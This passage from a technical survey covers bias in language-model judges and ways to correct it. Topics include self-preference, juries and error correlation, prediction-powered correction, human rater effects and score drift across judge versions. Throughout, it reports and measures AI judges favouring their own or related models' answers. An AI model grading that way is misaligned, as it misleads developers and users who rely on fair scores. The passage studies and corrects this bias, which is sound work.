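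Having a judge reason before its verdict doesn't consistently reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues retested an earlier claim that it does. After they subtracted the judges' preference for substitute answers, reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but increased it in others, especially for Qwen models and on general knowledge questions. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes raised self-preference slightly, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce it on IFEval. Shared beliefs could explain these results. Reasoning may help a judge notice a careless mistake, but a judge that shares the misunderstanding behind an answer can reason its way to the same wrong conclusion.

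### Changing the judge's internal activity

With an open model, researchers can also change the judge's internal activity by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers meant to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, built such vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families decided by majority vote which summary was better.

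One steering method subtracts the judge's average activity during biased verdicts from its average activity during unbiased ones. The other searches for a vector that makes the desired verdict more likely. The researchers also tested a prompt that warns the judge about self-preference and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original verdict. The two steering results come from tests without authorship labels.

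| Method | Wrong votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, difference of averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Training with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |

Steering reversed almost all the undeserved votes but made the judge much less accurate. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, with 40 correct votes for each model, and wrongly votes for its own summary in the other 20. The first steering method would correct about 19 errors and introduce 44, reducing accuracy from 80% to about 55%. The optimised vector would reduce it to about 61%, while DPO would raise it to 82%. The first method mostly made the judge vote against its own summary, whether or not that summary was better.

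The warning made matters worse, so developers can't assume that telling a judge to be fair is harmless. These results come from one small judge and one task, and they don't show whether steering a judge away from self-preference would also change how it grades related models. A vector that targets the judge's response to its own writing might not correct a factual error that the judge shares with those models.

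### Varying familiarity while holding quality fixed

None of these experiments varied familiarity alone. The synonym test came close, but it didn't measure how much the new words changed the text's predictability. Chae and colleagues controlled for quality statistically but removed the differences in wording that might matter most.

A more direct experiment could start with answers whose correctness is known. Researchers would produce two versions of each answer with the same facts and conclusion, one in wording typical of Qwen models and one in wording typical of Yi models. They would check that the first version is more predictable to the Qwen judge and the second to the Yi judge, and that people consider the two equally good. Both judges would then compare the unlabelled versions in both orders.

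Using two judges helps to distinguish a preference for familiar wording from small differences in quality that people miss. If the Qwen-like version were clearer, both judges should tend to prefer it. Suppose the Qwen judge chose it 58% of the time and the Yi judge 46%. The average, 52%, could reflect a slight advantage in quality or a taste that both judges share. The judges would differ from that average by six points in opposite directions, which would suggest that each favours familiar wording. Using more judges from each family would help to rule out differences in skill or taste unrelated to familiarity.

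Researchers could also change the judge instead of the answers. They could train two copies of one model on texts with the same content but different styles, check that both copies remained equally accurate, and have them grade the same answers. If each copy favoured the style it was trained on, the quality of the answers couldn't explain why the grades differed.

The results would help developers choose a remedy. If familiar wording caused much of the bias, carefully rewording the answers might be worth the risk of damaging some of them. If wording had little effect and judges still favoured similar models' mistakes, developers would do better to give the judge a reference answer.

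## Choosing a panel of judges and correcting their scores

Developers rank models on many tasks that have no reference answer to give a judge. A common precaution is to add judges from other model families, so that any one judge's favouritism counts for less. Developers can also have people grade a sample of the answers, then measure how far off the judge is for each candidate and correct the remaining scores.

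### Juries and recusal

In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller, diverse models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits them with showing that such panels beat single large judges on six datasets. The argument for juries dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that the majority's answer to a yes/no question is more likely to be right in a larger group, provided each voter is right more than half the time and makes mistakes independently. If nine independent judges were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right about 90% of the time.

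A panel also dilutes family bias, but models from the judges' developers keep some advantage. Suppose each judge adds 0.3 points on a 10-point scale to models from its own developer, and a panel has one judge from each of three large developers. Models from those developers gain 0.1 points in the panel's average score, while models from other developers gain nothing.

Leaving out the related judge for each candidate removes this advantage but can create another. Suppose the three judges differ in strictness and give equally good candidates 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0 respectively. The candidate related to the strictest judge is graded by the other two and averages 7.75, while the candidate related to the most lenient judge averages 7.25, even though the two are equally good. Developers who leave out related judges therefore have to adjust for strictness, as language examiners do when different raters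 mark different essays.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Condorcet's result depends on judges making mistakes independently, which language models rarely do. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. For each judge, Kohli listed which of 1,000 questions it got wrong, and then correlated the lists. The earlier formula for the effective number of judges, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], converts the average correlation *r* into a number of independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, *r* was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent votes. The other three tasks used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more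 plausible of two hypotheses.

| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Adding more judges would hardly help, because the number of effective votes approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows, and 1/*r* is 2.3 on RewardBench. On MNLI, five judges already gave 1.96 effective votes. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

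Choosing one judge per family didn't make the judges' errors independent. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the original nine were worth.

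Some of these comparisons put panels at a disadvantage, because a developer needs labelled answers to know which single judge is best but can take a majority vote without them. However, using labels to weight judges by their accuracy only raised the panel's MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%, while Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

To check whether hard questions explained the correlation, Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among questions that divided people to a similar degree. The shuffled errors had a correlation of only 0.06, which suggests that difficulty explained little of the original correlation. This doesn't fully answer the objection that Jo and colleagues raised about CAPA, because a question can be hard for language models without dividing people. But the cause hardly matters to a developer paying for verdicts,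 because judges that err on the same questions add little information.

Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't replace a panel. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that juries made of repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated. Asking for reasoning first didn't help in Kohli's test either, where it raised the error correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

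The formula for effective votes measures how well a panel averages out its mistakes, but it doesn't measure favouritism. If every judge overrates one candidate by 0.05, the panel's average overrates it by 0.05, whether the panel has nine judges or ninety.

### A second model that checks the first

A second model can read the first judge's reasoning and make the final decision, as an alternative to voting. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models*, with Qwen2.5-72B as the first judge and models from five other families as auditors. They planted misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that most people had chosen option B. The auditor saw the question, the cue, and Qwen's reasoning and answer, but no warning about bias.

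The best auditor depended on the cue. GPT-4o did best when the cue was a majority opinion, an expert's endorsement or a distracting remark. When the cue was the user's own opinion, GPT-4o lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%, while GLM-5 raised it to 89.0%. Across all four cues, Qwen alone was right 80.5% of the time. Always using GPT-4o as the auditor raised this to 82.4%, and matching the auditor to the cue raised it to 88.4%. However, matching requires knowing which bias is present, and developers usually don't know this.

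A model that resisted a cue on its own wasn't necessarily a good auditor. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of questions correctly despite the majority-opinion cue, but only 40.0% when it audited Qwen's reasoning. Developers therefore need to test an auditor with the model it will audit.

The study provides weaker evidence that auditors should come from a different family. In its same-family chain, Qwen2.5-72B audited the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, while auditors from other families audited Qwen2.5-72B. The chains therefore differed in both the auditor and the quality of the reasoning being audited.

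Wang and colleagues also didn't test similarity bias. The auditor makes the final decision, so its own favouritism can replace the first judge's. A GPT model may correct a Qwen judge that overrates a Qwen answer, but it's a poor choice when the candidate is another GPT model. The auditor should be unrelated to both the candidate and the first judge, so a leaderboard that covers every major developer would need several auditors.

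### Why consensus keeps a shared bias

Another approach adjusts each judge's scores towards the panel's average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models judge one another's answers to 500 prompts and converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. After each contest, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more when the result is surprising. UDA trains a small neural network to adjust the size of these changes and to soften each verdict, for example from a clear win to a narrow one. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the prompt. It is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten, without human labels.

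The researchers then tested the network on 100 new prompts with human ratings. The spread between judges' ratings fell by 63%, and the average correlation between a judge's ratings and people's rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' unadjusted ratings had a higher correlation with people's, at 0.89. A developer who has already paid for ten judges could average their ratings, so UDA would be more useful for adjusting a single judge later.

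Greater agreement among judges doesn't always make their scores more accurate. In one test, the 2025 preprint of *UDA* removed the inputs about the judge's own answer and retrained the network. The judges then agreed with one another slightly more than with the full method, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, worse than with no adjustment.

A simplified model that the researchers use to justify UDA also shows its main weakness:

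new bias = α × judge's own bias + (1 − α) × average bias of the panel

α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value moves the judge closer to the consensus. If one judge overrates a candidate by 0.6 and another underrates it by 0.6, the average bias is zero and both judges improve. If three judges overrate it by 0.6 and a fourth is fair, the average bias is 0.45. With α at 0.25, the three biased judges improve only to about 0.49, while the fair judge now overrates the candidate by 0.34. The average bias stays at 0.45 for any α, because moving judges towards their average doesn't change it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA might reinforce a bias that most judges share.

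### Subtracting a family term

The regressions described earlier estimate the bonus judges give related models, and the simplest correction subtracts that bonus from every score a related judge gave. For pass/fail verdicts, the subtraction has to happen on the log-odds scale. For example, if a related judge passes 80% of a candidate's answers (1.39 logits) and the estimated bonus is 0.3 logits, the corrected value is 1.09 logits, or a pass rate of about 75%.

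Subtracting a single average bonus for related models requires few labels. It requires none if the average is estimated from a crossed design, but then any bonus that every judge gives remains in the scores. The average can also be wrong for individual judges. If half the judges give their relatives an extra 0.6 logits and the others give nothing extra, the average is 0.3. Subtracting it leaves half the bonus in the first group's scores and wrongly lowers the scores that the second group gives its relatives. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found differences of this kind between families, so a developer should estimate a separate term for each judge when there is enough data.

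*CAREBench*, the child-safety test whose same-family term was −0.35 logits, used that estimate as a check and did not correct the published failure rates. Those rates come from a weighted panel of three judges that score each response from 1 (safe) to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight, GPT-5.4 has 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 5%. A response fails if its weighted score is at least 1.7.

The Opus judge decides most results. If it gives a 2 and the others give a 1, the total is 0.7 × 2 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.7, and the response fails. If Opus gives a 1, the response passes unless GPT-5.4 gives at least a 4, or GPT-5.4 gives a 3 and Gemini gives a 5. Any leniency that Opus shows towards Claude models will therefore affect the results almost as much as if it were the only judge, while favouritism by Gemini would have little effect.

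The researchers chose these weights because they matched human labels best. Agreement with people was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for equal weights, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also recalculated the results without Opus as a judge. Opus still had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4 a relatively high one, which is good evidence that self-preference doesn't explain Opus's position.

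The regression has no term for Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest failure rate, at 2.3%, so it can't show whether the Opus judge favours a newer Claude model. But adding 0.35 logits to Fable 5's failure rate would raise it only to about 3.2%, still well below the 7.0% for Opus, so a bonus of that size wouldn't affect its rank.

### Prediction-powered correction

A family term requires a theory about which resemblance matters. Prediction-powered inference requires only a random sample of each candidate's answers that both people and the judge have graded. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the basic version, which amounts to this:

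corrected score = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled answers

The second term measures the judge's average error, whatever the cause, and adding it cancels that error. To correct for favouritism, a developer calculates this term separately for the judge's relatives and for other models. Suppose a judge passes or fails thousands of answers from one relative and one unrelated model, and people grade 200 answers from each.

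| | Relative | Non-relative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Average human-minus-judge gap | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Corrected score | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The correction reverses the order. If the developer had pooled the labels, the average gap of −0.035 would have lowered both scores equally and left the relative four points ahead.

But the new order isn't reliable either. Suppose the gaps for individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.35, which for pass/fail grades means people and the judge disagree on about one answer in eight. Each average gap then has a standard error of 0.35/√200, or about 0.025. Because the two samples are independent, the difference between the corrected scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 0.035. The 95% confidence interval for the relative's lead runs from about −0.08 to +0.06, so the labels don't establish which model is better.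 They don't establish favouritism either, because the gaps differ by only 0.05, less than one and a half standard errors.

The developer would need about 770 labels per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between the gaps, and about 9,400 for the one-point difference between the corrected scores to reach statistical significance. Labelling both models' answers to the same prompts can reduce the number of labels needed. If the gaps for the two answers to a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error with 200 prompts falls from 0.035 to 0.025.

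The judge's verdicts still save some human labeling. Without them, the developer would need about 310 human labels per model to get the same standard error. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. Developers testing their best models will often have no judge that is more capable.

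A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the correction relies on the judge:

corrected score = human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Software chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets a value near 0. In large samples, the resulting estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. It can be less precise when there are very few labels, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 for its software. That minimum is far too low to separate close candidates, because with 15 labels for each model in the example, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.13.

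The labelled answers must also be a random sample. If people grade only the answers on which judges disagreed, the average gap reflects those difficult cases rather than the candidate's usual output. Labels that a developer has already used to tune the judge cause a similar problem because they tend to make the judge look more accurate than it is.

*CAREBench* has 1,021 human labels on responses from five models, or about 204 per model, which would be enough to attempt a separate correction for each. However, the researchers used human labels to choose the judges' weights and to supply examples for their prompts, so they would have to collect new labels, or tune the panel on one part of the set and correct with the other. The panel disagreed with people on about a fifth of responses, so the standard error of the difference between two models' failure rates would be around 4.5 percentage points.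 That would distinguish Opus (7.0%) from Gemini (31.9%), but not Gemini from Grok or Kimi (both 33–34%).

### When candidates share one correction

It is tempting to measure a judge's errors once and apply the same correction to every candidate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyses this shortcut using the Rogan–Gladen method, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. It relies on the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it fails. Their sum minus one is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. The corrected accuracy is:

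(pass rate + specificity − 1) / *J*

Suppose a relative is right 70% of the time and an outsider 74%. The judge passes 90% of right answers from either, but it also passes 50% of the relative's wrong answers and only 20% of the outsider's. It therefore passes 78.0% of the relative's answers overall and 71.8% of the outsider's. If the developer measures the judge's errors only on the outsider, *J* is 0.7 and the formula gives 82.9% for the relative and 74.0% for the outsider. The relative's lead grows from 6.2 points to 8.9 because a shared correction divides the original lead by *J*. This can't change which model is ahead, so a shared correction never fixes a wrong ranking. If the developer instead measures the judge's errors on the relative's own answers, the specificity is 0.5 and the formula correctly gives 70% for the relative.

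Fiedler found a failure of this kind in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a shared correction ranked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B in the wrong order with apparent confidence. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a *J* of only 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.53 on Qwen's. The unrelated judge, Mistral Large, had a similar gap, with 0.09 and 0.38. Both judges had trouble with Gemma 3's answers, so the gap doesn't look like family bias. Candidates can therefore need separate corrections even when the judge doesn't favour any of them.

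The same reasoning applies to a single correction for all relatives as a group. It requires fewer labels, but it assumes that the judge misjudges all relatives equally, and it leaves their order within the group unchanged. If two relatives are competing for first place, each needs its own labels. Chen and colleagues also prove that prediction-powered estimates are more precise than Rogan–Gladen estimates in large samples. The main attraction of the older Rogan–Gladen method is therefore that labels can be reused, but reusing them is unsafe where favouritism is likely.

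### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections treat the human scores as true. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) examined ratings on 7-point scales that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. Some raters were consistently harsh or lenient, and one mostly used the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models, but two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of it after a many-facet Rasch model adjusted for the raters' habits.

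Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and the new ranking isn't necessarily right. They couldn't fit a single model that included all the sources, so they fitted one for each. Comparing the results assumes that the separate scales are aligned, which is hard to guarantee when different raters graded different summaries.

The effect of strict raters depends on whether the same people grade both candidates. If they do, and are 0.03 too strict with both, both corrected scores fall by 0.03 and the comparison is unaffected. But suppose that in the example above, one group graded the relative's answers and was 0.03 stricter than the group that graded the other model's. The relative's true gap would be −0.03 and its corrected score 0.77, so it would again score higher than the other model. Developers should therefore assign answers to raters at random, hide which model wrote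 them and have the raters grade some of the same answers.

Random mistakes are less dangerous when they are equally common for both candidates. If people wrongly grade 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, true scores of 0.74 and 0.75 become 0.692 and 0.700. The gap shrinks by a fifth, but the better candidate still scores higher.

Like the regressions on human scores, these corrections don't remove any bias that people and the judge share. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out such a bias. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that several raters can reliably agree on a biased assessment.

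### Uncertainty about the prompts

A standard error also depends on what the developer wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that evaluators state their statistical assumptions. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to the agency's announcement, NIST's *New Report*. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, because the second also has to account for chance in which questions the test includes.

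The report demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which are regressions that treat some effects as random draws from a population, in this case the difficulty of the questions. It applies them to 22 language models on three tests with known answers, so judge favouritism doesn't arise. But the approach is close to the Rasch models described earlier, and a researcher could add the same severity and family terms.

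A correction can look too precise if its standard error ignores that some answers share a prompt. Suppose the 200 labels for each model come from 50 prompts, with four answers to each, and the human-minus-judge gaps for answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. By the same calculation as for correlated judges, each group of four labels is equivalent to 4/(1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 2.1, independent labels, so the 200 are equivalent to about 105. The standard error of the difference rises from 0.035 to 0.048. Sampling 200 different prompts, with one answer to each, would avoid this without requiring more labels.

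### Correct the scores, replace the judge or report a tie

Correction makes sense when the judge separates good answers from bad ones reasonably well for every candidate, and the developer can label a large enough random sample of answers from each model whose rank matters. It is most useful for moderate gaps, because a 20-point lead under every judge, related or not, probably doesn't need correction, and a one-point lead would require thousands of labels.

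Replacing the judge is better than correcting its scores when *J* is low for an important candidate. For example, Gemma 4 31B has a *J* of 0.18 on Gemma 3's biology answers, so the Rogan–Gladen formula would multiply any error in the pass rate by more than five. PPI++ would work better, but mainly by relying on the human labels, so the judge would contribute little. Replacement is also the easy choice when an unrelated judge is equally accurate. If the only unrelated judge is clearly worse, it may be better to keep the related one and correct its scores. In either case, the developer should check the chosen judge against human labels on the candidates being graded.

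When the confidence interval for the corrected difference includes zero, a leaderboard should give the two models the same rank and publish the interval. The models may still differ in quality. In the worked example, the relative could be anywhere from eight points worse to six points better. A developer who has to choose between them can decide on price or speed, or pay for more labels if a difference of that size would matter to users.

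## Keeping corrections valid when judges change

A correction applies to one version of a judge. Suppose a developer finds that a judge overrates related models by 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, and subtracts that amount from their scores. If the provider then releases a version that overrates them by 0.09, or doesn't overrate them at all, the correction is wrong. Providers can also change the model behind a name without announcing it. Exam boards have long dealt with a slower form of this problem, because human examiners' standards change as they work through a pile of essays.

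### Drift in human examiners

Rater drift is change over time in how a grader uses the scale. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated how strict essay raters were in five successive periods and found that the raters drifted towards the group's average. A correction based on their strictness in the first period would therefore have been too large by the last. Hoskens and Wilson also tried to test whether feedback reduced the drift, by having group leaders interpret the statistics and report to the raters. The comparison with a control condition failed, they believed, because of contamination through the leaders.

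Judges can drift in ways other than strictness. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) count any interaction between rater and time as drift, such as a growing preference for middling or extreme scores. In simulated data, their Rasch-based checks detected that growing preference well when it was moderate or large, but detected practice and fatigue effects more than 50% of the time only when those effects were very large. Myford and Wolfe studied real examiners in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009). They found that in a 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, some raters' accuracy changed as scoring progressed and others changed how they used the score categories.

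Drift among trained raters can have very little practical effect. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research in which accumulated drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on tests whose scores spanned 432 to 582 points.

### A severity term that changes over time

The ordinary many-facet Rasch model gives each judge one severity, α(*j*). To allow for drift, researchers give each judge a separate severity in each period *t*:

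log(probability of score *k* / probability of score *k* − 1) = θ(*n*) − δ(*i*) − α(*j*, *t*) − τ(*k*)

If a judge's severity rises from 0.2 to 0.7 logits, an answer that had a 62% chance of passing now has a 50% chance.

The new term brings back the problem we have when two judges grade no outputs in common. If a judge grades one set of models in January and a newer set in July, we can't separate a change in the judge's strictness from a difference in the models' quality.

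Common anchors make it possible to separate changes in the judge from differences between the models it grades. An anchor is a fixed output that the judge grades in both periods, so its quality can't have changed. If the anchors' log-odds of passing fall by 0.5 between January and July, the judge became 0.5 logits stricter, and any difference between the January and July models that remains after correcting for this reflects their quality. A second judge that graded both sets of models could also link the two periods, but only if that judge hadn't changed.

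Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, added the assumption that a rater's severity in one period is usually close to that in the previous one:

α(*j*, *t*) ~ Normal(α(*j*, *t* − 1), σ(*j*))

The standard deviation σ(*j*) measures how much rater *j* drifts. Uto had 15 people grade 134 essays over four days and told some of them to change their standards. One rater told to become steadily harsher went from a severity of −1.19 to 0.32, with a σ of 0.67, while eight of the ten ordinary raters had a σ below 0.2. In simulations with only two raters per essay, this model's severity estimates had a typical error of 0.28, compared with 0.40 for a model that treated the periods as unrelated.

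It is sensible to assume that people change gradually as judges, but this assumption suits language models poorly. A fixed version of a model should not drift, while an update may change it abruptly. Uto found that, when data were scarce, a strong prior expectation of little drift made the estimated changes smaller, so assuming gradual change could hide part of an abrupt one. Developers should instead estimate severity separately for each version.

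### How much judges change between versions

Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 audit of essay grading, shows how large these jumps can be. It covers 12 judges from four providers and 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions on the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. Agreement with human scores is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

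| Older and newer version | Change in average score | Change in agreement with people (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next, so the direction of one update doesn't predict the direction of the next. A school that graded one class with Sonnet 4.5 and a later, equally good class with Sonnet 4.6 would see a false decline of 133 points.

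Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli hypothesised that drift would be "silent", meaning that severity would change while agreement with people stayed the same. The hypothesis failed because agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. The Llama result was inconclusive.

The Llama case still shows how an agreement check could miss a change. The agreement measure falls as a judge's average moves away from the human average in either direction. Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points above the human reference and Llama 4 scored them 40 points below it, so the two were about equally far off in opposite directions. Nova Lite, by contrast, went from 148 points below the reference to 23 below, and its agreement rose.

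Comparing scores directly is more efficient. When both versions graded the same 20 essays, a paired test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift required about 100 essays. Recalibrating each Sonnet version on 100 human-graded essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, but any single recalibration could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

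Sunkavalli had each judge regrade 12 fixed essays at intervals to check that it was still the same model. By one of these checks, the provider had cut off access to Sonnet 4, one of the judges. Developers should therefore save the old version's scores on their anchors while they still have access to it.

Students wrote all the essays, so none came from a model related to a judge, and the study can't show whether an update changes similarity bias. The study also tested models through only one hosting service, so changes in that service's software may have contributed to the shifts.

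A single adjustment for severity often isn't enough after an update. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models on 348 machine-learning research proposals, and distinguished three kinds of change:

- **The whole scale moves.** Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and recalibration could correct most of the change in the average.
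- **The ranking changes.** Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals but 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. No single adjustment can fix this, so the developer has to regrade the proposals or keep the old judge.
- **The judge stops distinguishing quality.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. Recalibration can't recover distinctions that the scores no longer contain.

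Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems with about 200 gradings of anchors before using a new version. They set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, then applied them unchanged to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The check correctly indicated that recalibration was needed but underestimated the change, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 anchors but 0.73 on a larger set of proposals.

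A developer can avoid all this for a while by keeping the old judge. The developer may lose little by doing so, because newer versions aren't always more accurate. In their audit of judge replacement, Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax models on several tests and found no reliable gain in accuracy from any release to the next. But providers eventually withdraw old versions, so a leaderboard that runs for years will have to change judges.

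### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Many companies use a judge to monitor a product such as a chat assistant. If the average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, June 2026) proposed a method for telling these apart with anchors that people have already scored.

Li's main experiments used 200 anchors. After every five outputs from the product, the current judge regrades one anchor chosen at random. The method records the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and compares it with the average gap when monitoring began. The anchors and their human scores never change, so changes in the product can't affect this comparison.

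A sequential test then decides when the gap has changed enough to raise an alarm. It works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with a wealth of 1. For a bet that the judge has become more lenient, each new anchor changes the wealth as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (gap − baseline gap)]

The stake, λ, may depend only on earlier results. Suppose the baseline is 0.50, λ is 1 and each gap is either 0.40 or 0.60. Each gap then multiplies the wealth by 0.90 or 1.10. If the judge hasn't changed, the two gaps are equally likely, so the bets make no profit on average. If the judge becomes more lenient and 75% of gaps are 0.60, the wealth will typically reach 100 after about 100 anchors.

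If the judge hasn't changed, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100 (Ville's inequality). Li ran ten such bets, one for higher and one for lower scores on each of five criteria, and raised an alarm when any of them reached 100. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone checks the results. When Li instead repeated a standard 5% test after every new anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

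When the product's monitor and the anchors both raise alarms, Li's rule identifies the judge as the cause if the anchor alarm came first or followed within a set number of outputs. Li tested the rule with a limit of 300 outputs by instructing a judge to grade more strictly. The rule identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on another. The method also detected a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second.

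The guarantee limits how often the method flags an unchanged judge, but it doesn't ensure that the method will detect a changed one. Li also claims in the conclusion that there is a limit on how often the rule will attribute a change in the judge to the product, but the proofs don't establish one. In simulations with 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 outputs, the rule wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the product, because the product's monitor triggered long before the anchors' monitor did.

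The proof also assumes that the baseline is exact. If a judge's scores vary from one grading to the next, the developer can only estimate its average gap, and even a small error in the baseline will eventually cause a false alarm. Grading each anchor several times at the start reduces this risk.

### Testing whether an update favours relatives

A new version of a judge may be stricter or more lenient overall, and it may also score some candidates differently relative to others. For example, its developer may have trained it on newer outputs from its own model family, which could make that family's writing more familiar to it. Anchors from a single source can't reveal these relative changes. Li combined all the anchors into one test and left separate tests for different groups to future work. The essays and proposals in the other studies didn't come from competing model families.

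A natural extension, which remains a proposal, is to include outputs from several model families among the anchors and compare how the update changes their scores. Suppose the old and new versions give these averages on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Source of the anchors | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| The judge's relatives | 0.73 | 0.79 | +0.06 |

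The 0.02 increase for unrelated models estimates the general change in leniency. Subtracting it from the relatives' 0.06 increase leaves 0.04 specific to relatives.

This calculation needs no human scores, because both versions of the judge score the same anchors. But it measures only how much the judge's favouritism towards its relatives changed, not the total amount. If people rated both groups at 0.70, the old version already favoured its relatives by 0.03, and the update raised this to 0.07. If people rated the relatives' anchors at 0.77 and the others at 0.70, the old version underrated its relatives by 0.04, and the update removed the bias.

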